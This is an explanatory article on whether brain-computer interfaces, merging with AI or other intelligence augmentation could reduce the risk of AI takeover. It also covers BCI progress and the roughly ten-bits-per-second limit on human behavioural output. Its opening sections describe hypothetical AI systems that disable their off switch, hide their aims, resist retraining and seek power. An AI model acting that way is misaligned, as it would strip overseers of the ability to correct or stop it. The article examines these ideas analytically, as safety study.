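# Brain-computer coupling and intelligence augmentation as answers to the risk of AI takeover

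## What is an AI takeover, and what could it mean to join a mind to a machine?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. Most work on preventing a takeover concerns how to train, test and restrict AI systems. A smaller group of proposals aims to increase human intelligence so that people might keep up with machines that would otherwise surpass them. People might couple their minds to AI systems through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Or they might become much more intelligent without being connected to AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe the aim as a level playing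 field between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains.

### The takeover argument

The argument that AI could take over starts with how capable it could become. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who regard human extinction as the default result of building superhuman AI with present methods, see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding processors to an AI is easier than evolving a larger brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue more modestly that an AI no cleverer than a person could still gain great economic and political influence, because copies of it would be cheap to make and might coordinate better than people do.

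Such a system would be welcome if it had the right goals. An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Developers train a modern AI until its behavior scores well instead of writing its goals line by line, and more than one goal can produce a good score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct such an error. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, because skill at achieving goals is separate from the choice of goals.

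A wrong goal could lead a machine to seek power to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an everyday example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), in which a robot's only purpose is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but it cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for almost any final goal. Money, computing power and influence are useful in the same way, and Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence.

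The off switch also shows why people might be unable to correct the mistake. MIRI's researchers make the same point about retraining, since an agent that pursues one goal has a reason to resist acquiring another that would leave the first unachieved. People could overcome a kitchen robot's resistance, but a system more capable than its owners might resist successfully, perhaps by concealing its aims until it could. Russell thinks a different design could avoid this conflict. If a robot's only purpose is to serve human values, and it is uncertain what those values are, then a person reaching for the switch gives it evidence that it is about to do something wrong. The robot therefore benefits from letting the person press the switch.

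Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a fast route to takeover, in which AI systems quickly become far more numerous or intelligent, and a slow one, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer replace the systems that make them. Both end in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems that shape their future. Loss of control is a broader idea than takeover. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it could also result from a deliberate human decision to release highly agentic systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as losses of control, though he notes that they make later misbehavior more effective. For example, an AI that already runs a laboratory's security could easily sabotage it.

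The weakest step in the argument for AI takeover is from the claim that power is useful to the claim that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with a wide range of goals, but it does not follow that most intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. As evidence that AI systems may have similar scruples, he describes giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up the research. This is weak evidence because, as MIRI's researchers point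 out, a system can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having the values behind the answers. But Thorstad's logical point still holds that a takeover requires an agent with few concerns that compete with power, and instrumental convergence alone does not establish that training will produce one.

Experiments have not settled whether people could lose control of AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to a power-seeking system, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible," a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The studies found some evidence for most of the properties, but the evidence on situational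 awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was more negative than positive. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside the laboratory. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so later systems might show these properties more strongly. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger grew.

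People who want to join minds to machines, or to strengthen minds, usually accept the outline of the argument but try to remove its starting point, the gap in capability between AI and humans. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the idea, gains in AI capability would in principle be no problem if humans could improve themselves to the same level.

### The range of proposals

"Joining a mind to a machine" covers arrangements with little in common. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful way to sort them. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. For example, a driver is an entity, and the car is part of the system. The entity and the system can overlap to any degree, and in a merged person they would overlap a great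 deal.

For each proposal, it helps to ask where the goals come from, where the computing happens and who can disconnect it. Disconnecting a person from an AI does not necessarily stop the AI. When someone closes a chat window, the conversation ends but the model keeps running in a data center.

| Proposal | Where the goals come from | Where the computing happens | Who can disconnect it |
|---|---|---|---|
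| AI used through a screen | The user's requests, plus whatever training has put into the AI | Usually the AI company's computers | The user can leave; the operator can stop the AI |
| BCI that only reads | The person, as software interprets the signals; any AI behind it may have its own | The brain and an outside computer | The wearer, or a surgeon in the case of an implant; the operator can stop the software |
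| BCI that also writes | As above, but the device can also change the person's brain activity | The brain and an outside computer, with signals passing both ways | The wearer, if the wish to disconnect stays intact; whoever operates the device |
| AI meant to be part of the person | The person and the AI, in proportions nobody has specified | Divided between brain and machine | Unclear, since disconnection would remove part of the person |
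| Biological augmentation, no AI | The person | Living tissue | Nobody; there is no link to cut |
| Uploading | The person whose brain was the template | Computer hardware alone | Whoever controls the hardware |

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) defines "intellectual augmentation" broadly, as any technological improvement in decision-making or mental performance, so ordinary use of an AI through a screen already counts. It reserves "enhancement" for changes to the person's own functioning. A calculator gives the right answer without making its user better at arithmetic, and an AI adviser may likewise improve decisions without making its user better at deciding. But an adviser, unlike a calculator, could be programmed by its maker to nudge users toward choices that profit the company, so even at this end of the range, users' choices may serve the company's goals as well as their own.

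A BCI with read access records brain activity, which software, often a form of AI, then interprets. The sensors can sit on the scalp or be surgically implanted inside the skull, where they give sharper readings but carry greater medical risk. People with paralysis have used BCIs to operate tablet computers, wheelchairs and prosthetic limbs. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav describes how such a device might help with alignment. An AI presents possible outcomes, the person uses the BCI to signal how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to reach those with the highest ratings.

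Write access lets the machine change brain activity too, usually by electrical stimulation. Erler and Müller describe two-way devices as still in research and development. They discuss uses such as sharpening a person's focus and regulating soldiers' fear, and warn that a malicious third party could hijack a BCI. Fear and attention both affect whether a person switches a device off, so the wearer's power to disconnect is listed as conditional in the table.

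Merging is the strongest form of coupling. Elon Musk argues for something like this, saying that people must merge with AI or become obsolete. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an older proposal by Turney to link AGIs directly to human brains so that the two become one entity. niplav looked for a clear written explanation of how merging would work, found none, and reconstructed some possibilities. The human might supply values, as in the rating scheme, or do some of the thinking, such as the long-term planning in which a misaligned AI would be most dangerous. The human might also be able to override the AI's choice of action. In all of these cases one can still tell the person from the AI, and niplav concludes that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between the two.

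A BCI can also work without AI. One that enlarged working memory, or transferred a mental model from one person to another, would be a form of intelligence augmentation, which covers any way of raising human thinking ability. So would biological changes to the brain. Carlsmith lists these, along with BCIs and brain emulations, among the ways to obtain the main benefits of superintelligent AI without building superintelligent AI agents, though he expects that they might be slower or more expensive. Another candidate is the brain organoid, a small mass of neural tissue grown in the laboratory. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) compares organoids with BCIs as additions to the brain. It concludes that BCIs alone may reach a limit as AI advances, after which people would need organoids or a hybrid of the two. This conclusion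 rests on a theoretical model and imagined scenarios, not on trials in people. Augmentation without AI doesn't introduce a machine with its own goals. But it also leaves no AI to shut down, so society would have to restrain a greatly augmented person as it restrains anyone else, through law and the countervailing power of other people.

Uploading means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The copy would run on the same kind of hardware as an AI but have a human origin, and Carlsmith chooses to count it as human. Bostrom reasons that an upload might inherit the motives of the person copied, but that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. This would be one path to value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that it would have rejected beforehand. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered uploading the most promising of the enhancement proposals, in part because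 researchers could record and alter a digital brain without surgery. That ease of access would also help an attacker, who could seize the hardware and replace the upload with a mind loyal to them.

### The test: removed, reduced or moved

The danger in a takeover is a powerful agent that people cannot correct. A proposal removes the risk if no such agent remains, and reduces it if such an agent becomes less likely. It only moves the risk if such an agent still exists elsewhere, for example as an attached AI, a changed person, or a small group that obtained the technology first.

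Even a technical remedy that works perfectly can replace one risk with another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself. A fully aligned one would pursue the goals of the humans in charge of it, giving them an unparalleled concentration of power that plausibly nobody can be trusted with. The second outcome is not an AI takeover, but everyone outside the controlling group may still face a powerful agent they cannot correct.

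Whether people have lost control therefore depends on which people are meant. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it in the same situation. The test concerns other people as well as the person with the implant. A woman who can switch off her implant controls it, but her neighbors may have no control over what she does with it.

The risk of takeover also involves AI systems that are not joined to a human mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a solution has to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Suppose a thousand people merged successfully with well-behaved AIs while a company elsewhere trained a separate, misaligned one. The danger from that AI would still exist. Merging would reduce the risk if it made the thousand people better able to stop the AI, but it would also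 shift part of the risk to them if nobody could then restrain them. A reduction in risk can also be temporary. Hans Moravec, an early advocate of uploading, thought that uploads could keep pace with AGIs only by becoming very different from humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy infer that uploading might allow time for other approaches but would itself be only a short-term solution.

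## Why would merging with AI be expected to remove the danger?

People first proposed joining minds to computers as a way to think better, and only later as a defense against AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work. When he tracked his own working hours, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. Licklider accepted that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what it does. He hoped that a long period would come first, perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500, in which people and computers would achieve the most by working together. Later advocates of merging fear what comes after that period, so they want the partnership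 to outlast it.

### From partnership to protection

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would link neurons to computers, and that the nonbiological part of human intelligence would eventually dwarf the biological part. He argued that AI embedded in human bodies and brains would reflect human values because it would be us. But he conceded that nothing could give absolute protection against strong AI.

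Elon Musk made protection from AI the main purpose of merging with it. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why essay by Tim Urban based partly on conversations with Musk, explains his reasons. Musk had earlier said that nobody should build superintelligent AI, but by 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect, so he would try to influence how others built it. He feared that a small group might monopolize AI, or that AI might escape human control. He had co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman to prevent a monopoly by spreading the technology among many developers. Musk compared this to a world where everyone comes from Superman's home planet, which he thought would be much safer than a world with one Superman who has Hitler's personality.

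Neuralink was Musk's answer to the possibility of losing control of AI. Urban explains the idea through two parts of the brain, the limbic system, which produces drives such as hunger and fear, and the cortex, which does most deliberate thinking. People experience both as themselves. Musk thinks an implant connected to a personal AI in the cloud could become a third layer that people would also experience as themselves. If the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it, and if the AI disagreed with a plan, the person would feel in two minds about it. The idea made sense to Urban one night, but by the next day he was again picturing an outside system that he would talk to.

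According to Musk, the speed of the connection determines whether the AI becomes part of the person. If people communicate with it too slowly, it will act without them, remain "other" and be more likely to turn on them. He imagines that a fast enough link would let billions of human-AI pairs make decisions about the future together. Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than its human partner. Musk agreed that merging would not solve every problem but thought it was a step in the right direction.

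In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argues that if humans and AI both want to be the dominant species and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He therefore wants "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being, and he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario." It could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Altman thought the merge had already started, since phones, social media feeds and search engines were influencing what people did, felt and believed.

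In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy argues for BCIs by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that confining a superintelligence would fail because people are gullible and because it would spread across many computers, leaving nothing to unplug. He says that slowing AI down would fail because nothing exists to slow it down, and that safeguards added after training would fail because users keep finding ways around them. He proposes instead a "competitive substrate," hardware that would let human minds compete with AI. It would begin with products that people might buy anyway, such as glasses that record what the wearer sees and devices for sending messages by thought. As the connection improved, the silicon part of each person would overtake the biological part, and eventually only silicon would remain. McConaghy dismisses each alternative in a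 line or two and does not test his own proposal the same way. For example, the gullibility he cites against confinement would also endanger a person with an AI connected to their brain.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more cautious case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He worries that even friendly superintelligent AI might leave people living like pets, with no meaningful say over the world. He would rather have people work more and more closely with AI tools, eventually through BCIs, so that people exercise judgment at each step of a decision. They would then have less reason to leave high-level planning to an AI, and the AI would have fewer chances to act on values they do not share.

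### What Musk and Altman say in 2026

Musk now expects people to lose control. According to 赵's Chinese-language report, *马斯克最新访谈*, he told *The Economist* that AI would surpass human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten. He compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees. His proposals included regular safety meetings between the leading AI companies and a system for rivals to check one another's models.

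Musk went further on the podcast *The Builders* in October. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he considers it unworkable as engineering for people to control machines that think so much faster than they do. He hopes instead to build AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe, so that it would regard human civilization as worth preserving. This proposal concerns the AI's goals, so if it worked, it would protect people whether or not they had merged with AI.

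Musk has also changed how he uses the metaphor of a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which he hoped that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and another from April 2025 in which he thought it increasingly appeared to be. By October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports, he was suggesting that this role could amount to success if it helped superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, presents him as still believing that people and machines could become one.

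Altman has put money and effort into merging but has said less about it as a defense against AI. In January 2026 he and five others launched Merge Labs, a BCI company with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the company's first line of research, which combines ultrasound with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. The founders hope to reach much more of the brain than existing implants do, without pushing electrodes into it. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

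Merge Labs' name suggests Altman's old argument, but its backers give other reasons for building its device. Blania told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as AGI because it would help people be more creative, understand more and find the technology meaningful. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. Neither claims that the device would prevent a takeover.

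Altman's public statements this year also point toward restraint. In May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people." The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes this remark with suspicion in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called in November for AI companies to agree on limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits would keep the gap between people and AI from widening too far, and companies could adopt them long before Merge Labs had a product that might help people catch up.

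### Three arguments that need separate premises

Advocates of merging often combine three arguments: merging leaves no separate AI that could take over, people who keep pace with AI cannot be overpowered, and gradual change gives people time to correct mistakes. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

In a takeover, AI systems seize control from people. If every powerful AI were part of a person, there would be no separate AI left to do this. This assumes that no powerful AI remains unattached, and that an attached AI has no aims that conflict with that person's.

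Musk supports the assumption about aims by arguing that the AI would feel like part of the person. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that an AI's motives might be tied more strongly to ours if it were part of us than if someone programmed them in. Strad presents this as an intuition, and also asks whether a connection to a superintelligence would give a person control of it. Even if the AI felt like part of the person, its goals would still depend on how its developers trained it. niplav adds that the comparison with the limbic system is misleading because, unlike the limbic system, the new layer might be an agent that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals.

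Altman's version also requires the members of the team to care about one another, and merging doesn't guarantee that they would. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars over who will dominate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* points out that the team would have to include every person and every machine, even machines with no bodies.

**People who keep pace with AI cannot be overpowered by it.** On this argument, even hostile AI systems could not take over if people could match them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a version of it. The essay doubts that humanity can keep its "collective grasp on the world" without technological breakthroughs other than AGI, and predicts that one of these will be a faster fusion of people and machines.

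For the argument to work, a merged person must be about as capable as the best AI working alone, which depends partly on how fast brains and machines can exchange information. Enough people must also get the technology in time, and they must be able to keep one another in check. Musk's Superman comparison assumes that they would, but this depends on whether defenders can stop an attack before it does irreversible harm. If one person could release a deadly virus, giving a billion others the same ability would make the world more dangerous.

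The timing already looks doubtful. Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities could use the technology in about eight to ten years, and warned against developing superintelligence too far ahead of it. At the start of 2026, Core Memory described most BCIs as medical devices, with companies such as Neuralink testing implants in people who had paralysis or the nerve disease ALS. If Musk is right that AI will surpass people in about five years, the technology would have to move from experimental treatment to mass enhancement in that time.

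Even a successful interface might help only briefly. niplav imagines a BCI that makes people twice as good at supervising AI, an advantage that would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. This argument also doesn't require attaching an AI to a brain, since any sufficiently large and rapid increase in human ability would do. Augmentation without AI might therefore achieve the same result without adding a system that has its own goals.

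**Gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes.** Urban expects the third layer to arrive too gradually to surprise anyone, just as nobody went from an early home computer to a dating app overnight. Altman likewise wrote in a 2025 post, quoted by Torres, that "the merge happens slowly." McConaghy applies the idea to alignment. Aligning something a thousand times smarter than a person sounds hopeless, so he would start with an AI only as smart as a person and align it as it grows.

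Slowness helps only if people notice what is going wrong, still want to change it and are able to do so. Altman's 2017 essay casts doubt on all three conditions. He says that gradual processes are hard to notice, that he struggled to resist the algorithms competing for his attention, and that the process probably cannot be stopped. He also expects progress to be fast, which would leave less time for corrections than the word "gradual" suggests. McConaghy assures the reader that "it's all still you" even when silicon does nearly all the work, but he gives no test for telling when a step has gone too far. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would require safeguards before each increase in intelligence. A gradual merge would need a similar checkpoint for people.

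### How would merging make an AI safe?

niplav objects that no advocate seems to have written down how merging would lead to safe AI. Urban's essay is the most thorough attempt niplav found, but it leaves open whether the person and the AI would exchange thoughts or the device would simply make the person smarter. niplav finds it worrying that Musk built a company on this vision. Erler and Müller similarly find Musk's reasons for radical augmentation familiar but his account of how it would happen much less clear.

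The designs that niplav reconstructs differ in what the human contributes.

- **Values.** The simplest design is the rating scheme, in which the person scores outcomes for the AI to pursue. A more ambitious one would find the person's values in the brain and connect the AI to them directly. niplav doubts that this is possible, because the brain probably does not store its final goals separately from its habits and its ideas about how to reach those goals.
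- **Thinking.** People take over the work in which an AI is most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning. They might also predict how other people will behave, so that the AI never needed a detailed model of human psychology.
- **Decisions.** The person can overrule the AI, or the AI takes its choices directly from part of the person's brain.

If a person can overrule the AI's decisions, a misaligned AI would have a reason to disable the override, which is the off-switch problem. The design works if the AI already accepts correction, as Russell hopes his uncertain robot would, but then most of the safety comes from Russell's method. If people instead rate outcomes, they can rate only what they understand, and an AI might learn to produce outcomes that merely look good. Having people do the long-term planning seems more promising because it removes a dangerous ability from the AI instead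 of relying on its cooperation. It is also close to what Buterin wants. But developers would have to accept a system that plans at human speed while competitors used AI for everything.

None of these designs requires a BCI, and niplav's main argument against relying on BCIs for alignment rests on this point. A person at a keyboard can already rate outcomes, inspect an AI's reasoning and overrule its decisions. A BCI might let the person do so faster, perhaps fast enough to follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and catch undesirable thoughts. That could be valuable, but faster supervision will not help much if people do not know what kind of supervision makes an AI safe. The extra speed also would not favor safety, because researchers trying to make AI more capable could use BCIs too.

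In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes what a faster connection to AI might feel like. Bashkansky joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery, and imagines a morning there in 2027. A headband picks up a researcher's confusion about the labels on a chart and sends an AI agent an instruction to fix them. Later, while the researcher makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch sets off another task. Bashkansky hopes AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you." Yet the agent in the story is a separate system that has been working on its own for more than a day, and receiving instructions from a headband would not make its goals any safer. The researcher has also turned on automatic sending, which removes the chance to reconsider an instruction that typing, though slower, would give.

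niplav does not dismiss BCIs altogether. After collecting the arguments, niplav tentatively raised their estimated value for alignment by about half, while still thinking that other research, such as work on understanding the inside of neural networks, was a better investment.

### Who would merge, and what would they become?

Torres objects to merging even if it works. They accept that people have always used technology to extend themselves, from stone tools to pacemakers, but distinguish improving human life from replacing humans with something else. They focus on uploading, which Altman in 2016 called the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly, so Torres would classify them as a new species. If everyone became such a being, humanity would be gone even though no AI had defeated it.

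This objection is strongest against McConaghy, whose path ends with minds made entirely of silicon. It applies less clearly to Altman. In an earlier Truthdig essay, *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres argues that a superintelligence cannot become biological, so humans could join Altman's "one team" only by becoming digital. But *The Merge* allows for merging through electrodes or even friendship with a chatbot, neither of which requires anyone to give up their body.

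Supporters tend to deny that so much would be lost. McConaghy thinks that an interface becomes part of its user, just as a bicycle does, and that the person survives each improvement. Strad is less sure, and admits that the difference between merging with AI and being replaced by it might seem trivial given enough time, but building AI in order to merge with it could still carry more of human nature into the future than building a separate superintelligence would. This is a reason to prefer merging to replacement, but it doesn't answer Torres, who wants neither and calls for boycotts, protests and regulation to stop AI companies from bringing either about.

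Torres also asks who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers that ran digital minds. They expect wealthy technologists to save themselves and leave everyone else behind. They mostly cite how billionaires live, including gated communities, bunkers and plans for Mars, but this is weak evidence about who would get access to a particular technology. Advocates of merging say they want broad access. Musk told Urban that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, and Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, wants as many people as possible to be able to use its devices. But neither explains what would keep the price low or stop the first users from gaining a lasting advantage. Torres also quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who refuse to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate." If he is right, people would not have a free choice about merging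 even if everyone had access.

Torres sees a milder merge already under way in the classroom. They asked 350 university students whether they knew of someone in the class who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This does not show how common the practice was, because many students could have had the same few classmates in mind. Torres worries more that students who hand their thinking to AI may come to depend on it, so that losing access would feel like serious but reversible brain damage. Strad thinks the same kind of everyday technology is making people more capable. Both could be right, since a tool can make people more capable while they have it and less able to manage without it. That would weaken the case for gradual merging, because each step would make it harder to go back.

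## Can a brain exchange information fast enough to keep up with an AI?

Musk argues for merging with AI because he thinks people have plenty to tell a machine but no fast way to communicate it. Most of the evidence suggests that the limit is in the brain rather than the link. Implants have improved quickly and now come close to the speed at which people type and talk, but people seem to make choices at only about ten bits per second, however they express them. A slow link could still be enough to direct an AI that follows instructions.

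### From electrodes to words

Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An implanted BCI detects spikes near its electrodes, and software infers from them what the person is trying to do. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. As Vance describes the operation, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The implant is about the size of a quarter and sends its signals to a computer wirelessly.

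The software first has to learn what the signals mean. In a typical calibration session, the person attempts a requested movement, such as pushing a cursor to the left, while the decoder records which neurons fire. When the same pattern occurs later, the decoder moves the cursor. The signals change over time, so the decoder needs retraining. According to iXBT.com's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться»* (2026), Neuralink has reduced this work by training a general model on data from more than 50,000 hours of implant use. Its decoders now stay usable for weeks instead of days, and some participants spend ten minutes a week on calibration instead of ten minutes a day.

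Speech decoding works in a similar way, except that the person tries to say words and a language model helps choose the most likely sentence. Zhang et al., in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, pretrained a decoder on large and varied neural recordings and connected it to an AI model that handles audio. The share of wrong words fell from 24.69 percent with the previous method of this type to 10.22 percent. The improvement came from better software, so counting electrodes is a poor way to judge progress in BCIs.

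### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can work without anyone understanding how the brain encodes information, because it needs only a reliable statistical link between some neurons and an intention. The person can also help by noticing errors and adjusting. A device that writes to the brain, by contrast, has to produce activity that the rest of the brain can use. Electrical stimulation is also imprecise, because current from an electrode spreads to many nearby neurons that may do different jobs.

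Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to send information into the brain. In some kinds of blindness, the eye's light-sensing cells die but the nerve to the brain survives, so several companies implanted electrodes in the eye to stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a video camera. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of effort, every recipient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving abandoned hardware in patients' eyes. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has since done better. In a trial published in 2025, most participants who had lost their central vision could read letters or words with it.

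Other devices already write to the brain in useful ways. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which monitors the brain's rhythms and adjusts its pulses in response. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites work in which stimulating the brain to produce a sense of touch improved people's control of a robotic arm. These devices supply a sensation or steady a rhythm, but they do not deliver facts, plans or skills.

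Skills may be especially hard to deliver to a brain. Jiang imagines copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which developed together through practice. Stimulation might speed up practice, but Jiang doubts it could replace practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could directly write factual knowledge, which is closer to what a person working with an AI would want.

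### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the stage meant to produce the evidence for a marketing application. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permits a trial but does not approve the implant. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech. Its trial of a vision implant is still "upcoming," and the company has so far put that device in a blind cat.

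Researchers measure the speed of a cursor in bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of options, so ten bits pick out one option in 1,024. iXBT.com reports a new Neuralink record of 11.32 bits per second, which the company says is faster than most people without disabilities can manage. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports averages between 4.78 and 6.37 bits per second for people using an ordinary mouse, although its test may not have counted bits in the same way as Neuralink's. The non-invasive brain-computer interface in that paper stayed below half a bit per second. The headband that Bashkansky imagines would have to be far faster to replace a keyboard.

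Speech implants have advanced even more visibly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used one independently at home for two years and worked full time. In September, Paradromics (2026), a competitor of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had spoken in real time in her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. In October, Neuralink reported that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute within a week of first using its implant. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the system chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about one word in 17 wrong. Neuralink did not say whether the participant was copying set sentences or talking freely, so the speed is hard to compare with that of conversation.

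Chinese groups have also moved into human trials. In 2025, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai reported that a man who had lost all four limbs could play chess and racing games through an implant. Merge Labs is still researching its ultrasound method.

### The ten-bit estimate

Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to communicate with a computer. This is plainly true of people who cannot move or speak, but it is much less clear that everyone else has this problem, and Zheng and Meister argue that they don't.

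Zheng and Meister estimate how much information a person can turn into deliberate behavior. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Each character carries only about one bit, because a reader of English can often guess what comes next. The typist therefore produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key, since it doesn't change the text. A comfortable speaking rate of 160 words per minute gives 13 bits per second.

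A participant using Neuralink's implant produced 75 words per minute, which by the same arithmetic is about six bits per second. The implant would need to be slightly more than twice as fast to match an ordinary speaker. That speed would transform the lives of people who cannot talk, but it would not let them communicate faster than most people already do.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving to test whether the mouth and fingers hold back a faster mind. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. Studying the cube was about as slow as solving it, though he needed his fingers mainly for the solving. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*,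 that perception and movement seem to be matched to each other, so neither is a tight bottleneck.

Zheng and Meister ran no new experiments. As Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains, they combed through past studies and records, which produced figures such as these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
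| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube | 12 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, averaged across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a person's behavior conveys only about ten, as much as a single neuron in the cortex can transmit. They cannot explain why behavior is so slow. One possibility is that brains evolved to steer an animal through one place at a time and still follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage.

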